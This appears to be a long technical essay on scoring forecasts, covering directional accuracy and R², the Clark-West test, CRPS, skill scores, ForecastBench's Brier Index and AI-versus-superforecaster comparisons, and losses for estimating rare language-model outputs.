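For normally distributed changes, A²/Q is 2/π, or about 0.64. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time can therefore expect an R² of at most 0.01 × 0.64, or about 0.6%. The table also shows the result when the same forecaster makes every forecast as large as the average move.

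| Directional accuracy | R², best size | R², size of the average move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −64% |
| 55% | 0.6% | −51% |
| 60% | 2.5% | −38% |
| 75% | 16% | 0% |
| 100% | 64% | 64% |

For a forecaster who gets the direction right 55% of the time, the best forecast is only a tenth the size of the average move. A forecaster who always predicts a move of average size needs to get the direction right more than 75% of the time to beat a forecast of zero.

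Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, derives the same relationship in a slightly more general form that lets the size of the forecast vary with expected volatility. The proof assumes that whether the forecast gets the direction right is independent of the size of the change. It also assumes that the size of a change is a volatility known in advance multiplied by a random shock, whose average size doesn't depend on anything known in advance. Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones, instead of 0.64, because real returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution. A directional accuracy of 55% then corresponds to an R² of about 0.5%.

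Zhang tested the formula by combining artificial direction forecasts with real index returns. When the forecasts were as large as typical moves, R² was often negative at modest accuracy. Even forecasts of the best size sometimes had a negative R² by chance. With normally distributed changes and 55% accuracy, this happens in about one in four years of 250 daily forecasts.

The formula also assumes that every forecast is equally likely to be right. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time on a fifth of questions and 50% of the time on the rest still has an overall accuracy of 55%. If she knows which questions are in which group, she can forecast zero on the 50% group, and her highest possible R² rises from 0.6% to 3.2%.

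A forecast's accuracy may also depend on the size of the move. In *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, Jordà and Taylor (2010) imagine a currency whose return is equally likely to be +2%, +1%, −1% or −2%. Signal A is perfect for 1% moves but very noisy for 2% moves, and signal B is the reverse.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 7.07 | 7.07 |
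| Correct direction | 79% | 77% |
| Average profit per period | 0.66 | 1.04 |

Signal B is right slightly less often but earns much more, because its mistakes come when little is at stake. Squared error doesn't distinguish between the signals, and by that measure both are far worse than always forecasting zero, which has a root mean squared error of 1.58. An investor who needs only a direction would still want either of them.

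Something similar seems to happen in real markets. *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* (Guo and Wachter, 2026) studies variables that economists have used to predict the US stock market. Forecasts from most of these variables have a negative out-of-sample R². Portfolios that bought or sold the market according to the level of each variable, without a numerical forecast, still earned significantly more on average than their exposure to the market would explain. The variables apparently contained useful information that the usual numerical forecasts obscured.

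### The Clark-West adjustment

Zero also has an advantage over any fitted model. If nothing is predictable, zero is the best forecast, but a fitted model will still pick up accidental patterns in past data and forecast small changes. These forecasts are unrelated to what happens next, so they raise the model's expected squared error by the average of f².

The effect can be large. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, calculate that forecasting with the average of the last ten changes gives a squared error about 10% higher than forecasting zero. With 100 past changes, the difference is about 1%. They also simulated unpredictable series and forecast them with a regression fitted to the previous 120 observations. Over 144 forecasts, a forecast of zero beat the regression in 90.3% of simulations. So when a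 forecast of zero beats a model, this is weak evidence that the model's variables are useless.

Their remedy is to subtract the average of f² from the model's squared error before comparing it with zero's. For a single question, the adjusted difference is:

y² − [(y − f)² − f²] = 2fy

The test therefore checks whether forecasts and outcomes tend to have the same sign, giving more weight to large forecasts and large outcomes. The evaluator averages 2fy over all questions and divides the average by its standard error. In *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, Clark and West (2006) recommend treating a result above 1.282 as significant at the 10% level and one above 1.645 at the 5% level.

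In 48 sets of simulations where the larger model had no additional predictive power, the adjusted test at the 10% level gave false positives about 8% of the time. The unadjusted test typically gave them less than 1% of the time, which makes it far too conservative about favoring the larger model. The adjustment also makes real skill easier to detect. If changes are normally distributed, directional accuracy is 55% and forecasts are of the best size, the expected advantage over a forecast of zero reaches two standard errors after about 2,500 independent forecasts without the adjustment and about 625 with it.

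The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Clark and West used interest rates to predict monthly changes in four exchange rates against the US dollar. Their forecasts had a higher squared error than a forecast of no change for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc. After the adjustment, the test rejected unpredictability at the 5% level for the Swiss franc and the Canadian dollar.

Forecasts can pass the Clark-West test and still be less accurate than a constant forecast of zero. D's test statistic is 6.9 and E's is 6.1, although both have a strongly negative R². The test adds back f², which removes the penalty for forecasts that are too large, so multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the statistic unchanged. It therefore tests for information that could be useful after the forecasts are rescaled, while R² shows whether they are worth using as they stand.

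The test also requires care with language models, because their forecasts don't come from the kind of regression its theory covers, which turns into the simpler forecast when some of its coefficients are zero. The average of 2fy still measures whether forecasts and outcomes move together, but in a rising market a model that always forecasts 0.1% could pass. Like the Pesaran-Timmermann test of direction, the simplest version of the test assumes that questions are independent.

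Even a real correlation between forecasts and returns may be of little practical use. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models under rules registered in advance. The daily forecasts of one model, Kronos-small, had a correlation of 0.133 with returns in the validation data and 0.116 in a new test, which was statistically significant. But trading on the forecasts earned less than holding the futures throughout. In a later test on Nasdaq futures, the correlation was −0.008.

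### A score that gives zero no credit

In their study of stock forecasting, Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their score is 0 if the forecast is zero or has the wrong sign. Otherwise it is:

100 × 2 × min(|f|, |y|) / (|f| + |y|)

If a share rises 5%, a forecast of +3% earns 75 points, +0.5% earns 18, and −1% earns nothing.

The main test had 396 tasks on S&P 500 companies, with horizons from one to 126 trading days. The researchers compared leading language models with a momentum rule, which assumes that recent price trends will continue, and with two smaller models (8 and 30 billion parameters) they had trained using the score as a reward. In the table, "size agreement" is the average score on forecasts that got the direction right.

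| Forecaster | Right direction | Size agreement | Score, 396 selected tasks | Score, all 412 candidates in last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 60.0% | 70.0 | 42.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2% | 58.2 | 45.5 | 26.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 60.4 | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 64.2 | 52.4 | 19.3 |
| Trained 8B | 72.1% | 65.2 | 47.0 | 25.9 |
| Trained 30B | 78.3% | 69.8 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

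The researchers used the outcomes to choose the tasks, keeping a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the share price move that followed. This removed many of the cases where the evidence was misleading, so a forecaster who simply follows the evidence will do well. Being right about the direction 80% of the time would be extraordinary on unselected tasks, but it is less impressive here.

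For the last period, March to June 2026, they also reported scores on all 412 candidates, of which 130 had passed the selection. Every score fell, and although the trained 30B model still came first, the momentum rule beat the other four models.

The leading models' scores also dropped by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the last, while momentum's score stayed stable. Guo and colleagues present this as a weakness in forecasting. But these models were all released in June 2026 or later, so their training data may have included information about the earlier outcomes, which could also explain the drop.

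A larger problem is that the score doesn't reward forecasters for reporting the average return they expect. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall 5%. The average return is zero, and forecasting zero earns nothing. Forecasting +5% earns 100 points half the time, or 50 on average, even though the forecaster can't tell which way the share will move. The problem largely remains when a rise is slightly more likely than a fall. If the chance of a rise is 55%, the average return is still only +0.5%.

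| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected direction-magnitude score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.00 | 0 |
| +0.5% (the true average) | 24.75 | 10 |
| +5% | 45.00 | 55 |

The score also doesn't penalize predicting a move when nothing happens. On the 1,000 invented questions, E averages 8.0 points, D 7.0, S 3.2 and N zero. E also came first when only the moves counted.

Forecasts with little information can score many points. If returns are normally distributed, a forecaster who knows the usual size of moves but guesses their direction can expect about 33 points. Only the trained 30B model scored higher on all 412 candidates. The comparison is rough because real returns aren't normally distributed, but an experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. When the researchers shuffled the trained 8B model's forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, its directional accuracy fell to 51%,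 but the shuffled forecasts scored 28.3. Before training, the same model scored 24.0, although it got the direction right 65% of the time.

Much of the improvement from training therefore came from making larger forecasts. The researchers calculate that better size agreement accounts for about 84% of the 8B model's gain and 79% of the 30B model's. Multiplying all the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only to 31.6, compared with 47.0 for the trained model, so some of the gain from size agreement reflects a real ability to predict which shares would move most.

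### Are the models' forecasts too small?

The leading models' median ratios of forecast to actual move are between 0.37 and 0.44, which is too small under Guo and colleagues' score. Under squared error, the best ratio depends on how often the forecaster gets the direction right.

As a rough guide, the earlier formula gives a median ratio of about 1.18 × (2a − 1) if changes are normally distributed and every forecast has the size that minimizes expected squared error.

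| Directional accuracy | Best median ratio |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 67% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.71 |

On the 396 selected tasks, the leading models were right about 80% of the time, so their forecasts were too small by this standard too. But an individual task would give no indication of how much the selection had raised a model's chances of being right. According to Zhang, directional accuracy in financial forecasting is typically between 55% and 60%. At that accuracy, the models' forecasts would be too large.

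The two trained models had median ratios of 0.79 and 0.86. These ratios would suit a forecaster who is correct about 83% to 86% of the time, which is more often than either model was, even on the selected tasks. If the developers had wanted forecasts of the average return, training would have moved the models' forecasts too far from zero.

A small median ratio is therefore poor evidence of a fault. A better check would be to regress actual returns on forecasts across all the candidate tasks and see whether the slope is above 1.

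### Asking for a distribution

A forecast of zero can mean that the share will hardly move, or that a large rise and a large fall are equally likely. The usual way to tell these apart is to ask for a probability distribution and grade it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that adds up Brier scores over every threshold. scoringrules gives an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate:

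CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, y is the outcome, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second reduces the score by an amount that grows with the forecast's uncertainty. Lower scores are better. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

The table returns to the share that is equally likely to rise or fall 5%.

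| Forecast | CRPS if +5% | CRPS if −5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +5% for certain | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% chance of each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the last row, a draw from the forecast is 5 points from the outcome on average, and two draws are 5 points from each other, so the score is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5. The honest forecast's score is half that of either single number, where lower is better, and guessing a direction no longer helps. On the 1,000 questions, the CRPS is 0.50 for N, 0.475 for B and 0.374 for S.

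CRPS rewards predicting the likely size of moves much more than a slight ability to predict their direction. For normally distributed changes, replacing a forecast of exactly zero with a distribution centred on zero with the correct spread improves the score by 29%. Predicting the direction with 55% accuracy then improves it by only another 0.4%. A model that beats a forecast of exactly zero on CRPS may therefore be able to predict a share's volatility but not its direction.

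Evaluators can calculate CRPS from a sample of forecasts. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) calculates it as the average distance between the sampled forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of sampled forecasts. The sample can come from running a language model several times on the same question. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) used ten runs per question because most of the methods it tested gave only single numbers.

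The spread of repeated answers measures how much the model's output varies, which may have little to do with how uncertain the outcome is. A model that gives its best estimate of the average return might output 0.1% ten times. CRPS would then score these answers as a forecast that the return will certainly be 0.1%, even if the model would have given a wide range when asked for one. Asking directly for percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, avoids this problem.

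## Choosing the simple forecaster to compare against

A Brier score of 0.142 means little without another score to compare it with. A skill score makes that comparison by giving the share of a reference forecaster's error that a forecaster removes:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference forecaster's score)

A skill score is 100% for perfect forecasts, 0% for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. Out-of-sample R² is a skill score for squared error. Its reference is normally the average of past outcomes, although some studies of share returns use a forecast of zero instead.

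On the 1,000 invented questions, S has a Brier score of 0.142 and B has 0.185, so S's error is 23% lower. With the log score, S has 0.272 and B has 0.394, so S's error is 31% lower. Nobody could expect to do better than S, even though these percentages may look low.

### Four possible references

An evaluator could also compare S with a forecaster that gives every outcome the same probability (50% on a yes-or-no question), with the last known value, or with a market price. In the table, the last value counts as a forecast of no change with 100% probability, which makes it identical to N. The market price in the table comes from an ideal market and reflects all the information S has.

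| Reference | Its Brier score | Skill of N | Skill of B | Skill of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.667 | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Last value | 0.200 | 0% | 7.5% | 29% |
| Base rates | 0.185 | −8% | 0% | 23% |
| Ideal market price | 0.142 | −41% | −30% | 0% |

N has 70% less error than a forecast of 50% on every question, even though it doesn't use the questions' content. A high skill score against the 50% baseline may therefore show only that a forecaster expected most answers to be "No".

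Repeating the last value is a suitable baseline for numerical forecasts, where it is often hard to beat. For forecasts of categories, it assigns 100% probability to no change, so its log score becomes infinite the first time the value moves. Every forecaster with a finite log score then gets a skill score of 100%.

Base rates are usually a better choice for yes-or-no questions, but the evaluator has to decide which questions to group together. In an equal mix of ForecastBench's vaccine questions (base rate about 0%) and swimming-record questions (99%), the overall base rate is close to 50%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of each type would have 98% less error than one who always gives the overall rate. The same forecaster would have no skill if the reference also used a separate base rate for each type.

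A market price is the most demanding of the four because it reflects the research of everyone who trades. Even a well-informed forecaster can have a skill score of zero against a price. S, for example, scores zero against the ideal market even though its forecasts use everything that can be known. The evaluator also has to choose which date's price to use, because prices tend to become more accurate as an event approaches.

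Another option is an older AI system. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking by the forecasting website Metaculus that sets the skill of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at zero. This makes it easy to track progress, but a model that scores zero may still have some forecasting skill.

Ideally, everyone who ignores the questions would get the same score. The Peirce and Heidke scores do this for categorical forecasts by giving zero to any constant answer. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that no score can do this for probabilities if it is strictly proper and averaged over questions. Suppose the event has a 5% chance on every question. A strictly proper score must give someone who always says 5% a better expected score than someone who always says 50%, even though neither has read the questions.

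They conclude that no single benchmark for skill exists. They suggest either asking whether a forecaster beats the best uninformed forecast, or comparing different systems' scores without using the word "skill".

### When a skill score stops being proper

If the reference score is fixed in advance, as when the base rate comes from earlier data, turning a proper score into a skill score doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score. But evaluators often use the base rate of the questions they are grading, which makes the reference score depend on the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the Brier skill score is then proper only in the limit of a very large sample.

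Suppose a forecaster knows that, of ten events, one will happen, eight won't, and the last has a 50% chance. If the last event happens, the base rate is 20% and the reference score is 0.16. If it doesn't, the base rate is 10% and the reference score is 0.09. The evaluator divides by the reference score, so an error on the last event lowers the skill score less if the event happens. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill score by reporting 36% for that event instead of 50%.

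The distortion depends mainly on the number of events. With one known event among 1,000 questions, the best report would be 33%, but with 50 it would be 49.5%, which is close enough to the truth for most purposes. If no event happens, the reference score is zero, so the skill score is undefined.

Calculating a skill score for each question and then averaging the scores is much worse, even if the reference is fixed in advance. Suppose the market price and the true chance are both 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the price's squared error is 0.0001, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's squared error by 10,000. If the event happens, the division hardly changes the error. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting a chance of about one in a million instead of 1%.

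### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the ranking unchanged

Subtracting one score from the other avoids these problems. A forecaster's "edge" is the reference's score minus the forecaster's own, averaged over questions. The forecaster's best report stays the same, as it does when we subtract a rival's score.

If everyone answers the same questions, the ranking also stays the same whichever reference is used. A forecaster's average edge is the reference's average score minus the forecaster's, and the reference's average is the same for everyone. Against B, the edge is −0.015 for N and 0.043 for S. Replacing B with a market price would shift both numbers equally, even if the price differed on every question. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where ranking models by their edge over the market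 gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

Comparing forecasters against a baseline can change their ranking when they answered different questions. Someone who chose only easy questions might have an excellent Brier score without beating the baseline. Correcting for differences in question difficulty is one of the main problems in comparing AI systems with people who made their forecasts years earlier.

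### ForecastBench and its reference forecaster

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of AI forecasting with two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series. For example, one question asks whether the average temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a given date than on the day forecasts are due. Many of these questions are about direction, and "no change" counts as "No". The market questions come from four forecasting websites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Some models also receive the website's own forecast, called the market price here for simplicity, which is ten days old when forecasts are due.

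In the original comparison, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions in July 2024. The comparison also included a simple reference forecaster, which gave 50% on every dataset question and copied the market price from the due date on every market question. The overall score weights the two question types equally.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
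| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Simple reference | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

On market questions, the simple forecaster matched the superforecasters and beat every language model. On the full set of 1,000 questions, it came 17th, ahead of GPT-4o when GPT-4o was not given market prices.

However, the market figures are somewhat unfair to independent forecasters. Many questions were still open, and Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on those questions by how close they were to the latest market price. A forecaster who copies an earlier price therefore does well even if the market is wrong.

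Later results show how much the reference matters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compare forecasters with someone who always says 50%. By that standard, superforecasters achieve 68% of the possible improvement and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 achieves 60%. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had closed by August 2026, the Brier score was 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market price. The superforecasters' skill score is therefore 67% against a constant 50% but only 17% against the market.

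Newer models and the superforecasters answered different questions, so ForecastBench now adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, the organisers fit a statistical model in which each Brier score is the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question. This lets them compare two forecasters who had no questions in common, using other forecasters who shared questions with each. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues describe their relative performance as fully extrapolated through intermediate models.

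### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. The index is easier to read than a Brier score, but 50 is not a good general standard for an uninformed forecaster. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50% as "an uninformed guess", which is true if the forecaster doesn't know the base rate or if the base rate is 50%.

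| Base rate | Index for always giving the base rate | Index for always saying 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 29.3 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| 10% | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| 5% | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 1% | 90.1 | 90.0 |

On questions with a base rate of 5%, a forecaster who always says 5% gets an index of 78, and a neutral predictor does almost as well. An index of 75 on these questions would be worse than either, even though it seems halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

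Kučinskas and colleagues originally stated that the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. They withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that this doesn't follow. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points. If an event has a 5% chance, a forecast of 0% scores 100 if the event doesn't happen and 0 if it does, for an average of 95. The honest forecast of 5% scores 95 if the event doesn't happen and 5 if it does, for an average of 90.5.

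Averaging the Brier score over many questions before taking the square root reduces this incentive. Kučinskas and colleagues show that with ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best report is already very close to 70%. But the incentive fades more slowly for rare events.

| Independent questions, each with a 5% chance | Report with the best expected index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0% |
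| 100 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 4.9% |

If the event in every question had a 0.1% chance of happening, 0% would still be the best forecast to report on tests of up to about 3,500 questions. The index therefore gives forecasters a poor incentive on tests made up entirely of rare events.

In a mixed test the problem is tiny, because one rare event hardly affects the average. With 500 questions and an average Brier score of 0.08, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance scores best by reporting about 4.95%. The index also leaves ForecastBench's ranking unchanged, since the organisers average the Brier scores before converting them to the index. But switching to the index did move the projected date for AI to catch up with superforecasters, based on a straight-line trend, from March to May 2027.

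### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent information. It was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

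Each test starts by assuming that an AI system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, so none could reject equal accuracy. This does not show that the forecasters are equally good, especially as the superforecasters' 57 closed market questions count for half of their overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, that the comparison relies on extrapolation, and that results may shift as more questions close. It considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI doing better.

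Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected later that month in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. It also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. But the superforecasters did forecast only once for the benchmark, and questions had about eight forecasters on average. Good Judgment also argues that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

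The company cites US interest-rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters still have an advantage. The *Financial Times* found that an AI system only matched the market on these decisions. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One such success is weak evidence, because if the true chance was 93%, someone who said 100% would still beat the market 93% of the time.

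The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but appears not to have published any results by early December. A Metaculus contest provides more recent human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. These results support the finding of near-parity, at least for the questions in that contest, and an outdated human baseline can't explain them.

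### What copying the market price would score

Good Judgment also complained that nobody had tested whether the leading systems were mostly copying market prices. The organisers had themselves documented this copying in GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it gave exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions.

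A pseudonymous forum author, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what pure copying would score. On market questions, the published index works like this:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

Published index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

Here C is the market's average Brier score over all closed market questions, using prices from the day forecasts were due. This definition matches the organisers' account of their method and reproduces the published result for superforecasters. In August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6.

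The prices that forecasters saw were ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 worse. Someone who copied them would therefore have scored 70.93.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, given the price | 68.1 |
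| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians over 30 paired runs. Seeing the price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have done better by simply repeating it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the displayed price would have. Without the price, the models may have done worse than a base-rate forecaster. If 26.7% of answers were "Yes", as in Polymarket's overall record, always forecasting 26.7% would score about 56.

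Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test uses the adjusted score, which compares forecasts with the due-date price. The post mistakenly describes this as the price forecasters "were handed", but the question set gave them a different, less accurate price. Compared with that price, fewer entries would probably be significantly worse, and a few might be significantly better.

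Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) both beat the due-date price. Dominus defends leaving out the correction on the grounds that others had singled out both entries weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the human comparison in 2024. But Cassi's system drew attention because it had already done well on many of the same questions, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

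The formula also explains why the superforecasters' index changed without any new forecasts. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although their adjusted score was the same, because C had risen by 37% as harder questions closed. The same C applies to every entry, so Cassi's system overtook them because its adjusted score, −0.0220, was slightly better than theirs.

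About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. On those questions, a forecaster can do only slightly better than the market but can do much worse. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. An average over all market questions can therefore hide skill on the uncertain ones.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, leave out near-certain questions, those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, and hide the price from the models. On the 144 questions they scored, the market's initial prices had a Brier score of 0.215, a skill score of only 14% against always forecasting 50%. The same calculation for the due-date price on ForecastBench gives about 69%. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested still did worse than the market. Choosing questions by price is fair because the price is known in advance,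 but a test built this way can't measure how well a model handles probabilities near zero.

A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still have information that the market price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tests for this by comparing predictions based on the price alone with predictions based on both the price and a forecast. The improvement in log score measures how much information the forecast adds. It was about 0.001 for language models on ForecastBench, with no sign of growth between 2024 and 2026, and about 0.09 for superforecasters.

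The figure for superforecasters comes from a single round with 56 market questions, so its size is uncertain. The figure for models covers standard language models, which the organisers ran themselves. Systems from outside teams, which can search for information, did somewhat better, though the researchers consider that result fragile. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a system like Cassi's adds information to the market price.

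## Estimating how often a language model fails

Most forecasts concern events that happen once, so evaluators can compare a probability with only one outcome. To check an estimate of how often a language model fails, they can run the model many times and compare the estimate with the measured failure rate. But some failures are too rare for ordinary testing. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, a test of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of finding none.

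### Scoring against a measured probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created the test that later work on this problem has built on. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model took a random string of tokens (words or parts of words) as input and output the most likely next token according to its own probabilities. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. The tokens were harmless, but estimating the chance of a rare harmful output is the same problem.

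The random strings came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In two cases fewer than 256 tokens qualified, so they used all of them. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ times (65,536).

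| True probability | Expected occurrences in 65,536 runs | Chance of seeing at least one | Expected occurrences in 4.3 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.66 | 48% | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0066 | 0.7% | 430 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00007 | 0.007% | 4.3 |

Counting occurrences in 65,536 runs therefore usually gives an estimate of zero, which squared error hardly penalises. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, has a squared error 81 times as large. But a developer who believed the estimate of zero would expect no failures in ten million answers, when there would be about 100.

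Measuring the true probability removes much of the luck from the comparison. If the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is zero, the event's own uncertainty adds about a million times as much to the expected Brier score as the estimator's error does. Scoring against single outcomes would hide that error in chance variation, but an evaluator who knows the true probability can calculate the error directly.

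### Itakura-Saito loss

Wu and Hilton wanted a score that treats a tenfold error alike whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. They chose Itakura-Saito loss, which comes from research on telephone speech in the 1960s and depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

Itakura-Saito loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. If the estimate is ten times too high, q/p is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. If it is ten times too low, q/p is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7.

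| Size of error | Loss if too high | Loss if too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 94 |

The loss is also proper. Suppose someone estimating a failure probability thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, about 5 in a million. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, a common alternative, is not proper, and its expected value is lowest at an estimate of 1 in 10 million. For a model that gives ten million answers a day, the average correctly implies 50 expected failures a day, while the estimate of 1 in 10 million implies one.

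An estimate of zero makes q/p infinite, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton solved this by replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring, so that b acts as a floor. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and distribution. To avoid overstating a method's accuracy, they scored each token with a correction fitted to the other tokens.

This correction changes what the score measures. If a method returned zero for every token, the correction would replace all its estimates with b, and the best b is the average of the true probabilities. This neutral predictor would become a base-rate forecaster without having supplied any information about the base rate. Wu and Hilton include the best constant as a baseline, with an average loss between 2.49 and 2.62 depending on the model. The best method had a loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model, which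 is a skill score of 44% against the constant. An estimator would get the same loss if every estimate were 11 times too high or about 4 times too low.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that the correction requires knowing the true probabilities. A developer testing a new model would not have them, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate. Their alternative, the shifted-power loss, scores the original estimates:

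Loss = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The loss uses a weight function, as proper scores do, with a weight of 1/(t + ε)^α at each probability t. Moving the estimate p away from q in either direction increases the loss, so the loss is lowest only at p = q, which makes it strictly proper for a single token.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite. It has the same effect as adding ε to both the estimate and the true probability before using the formula without ε, so an estimate of zero is treated as ε.

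The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates compared with overestimates. In the table below, ε is negligible and the losses are rescaled so that they don't depend on q.

| α | Equivalent score | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier (halved) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Log, for small probabilities | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 |
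| 3 | – | 0.4 | 40.5 |

For a rare event, the log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate of the probability almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, and Itakura-Saito loss does the reverse. The log score is nevertheless known for penalizing forecasts that are too low, because its penalty is infinite when an event forecast at zero probability occurs.

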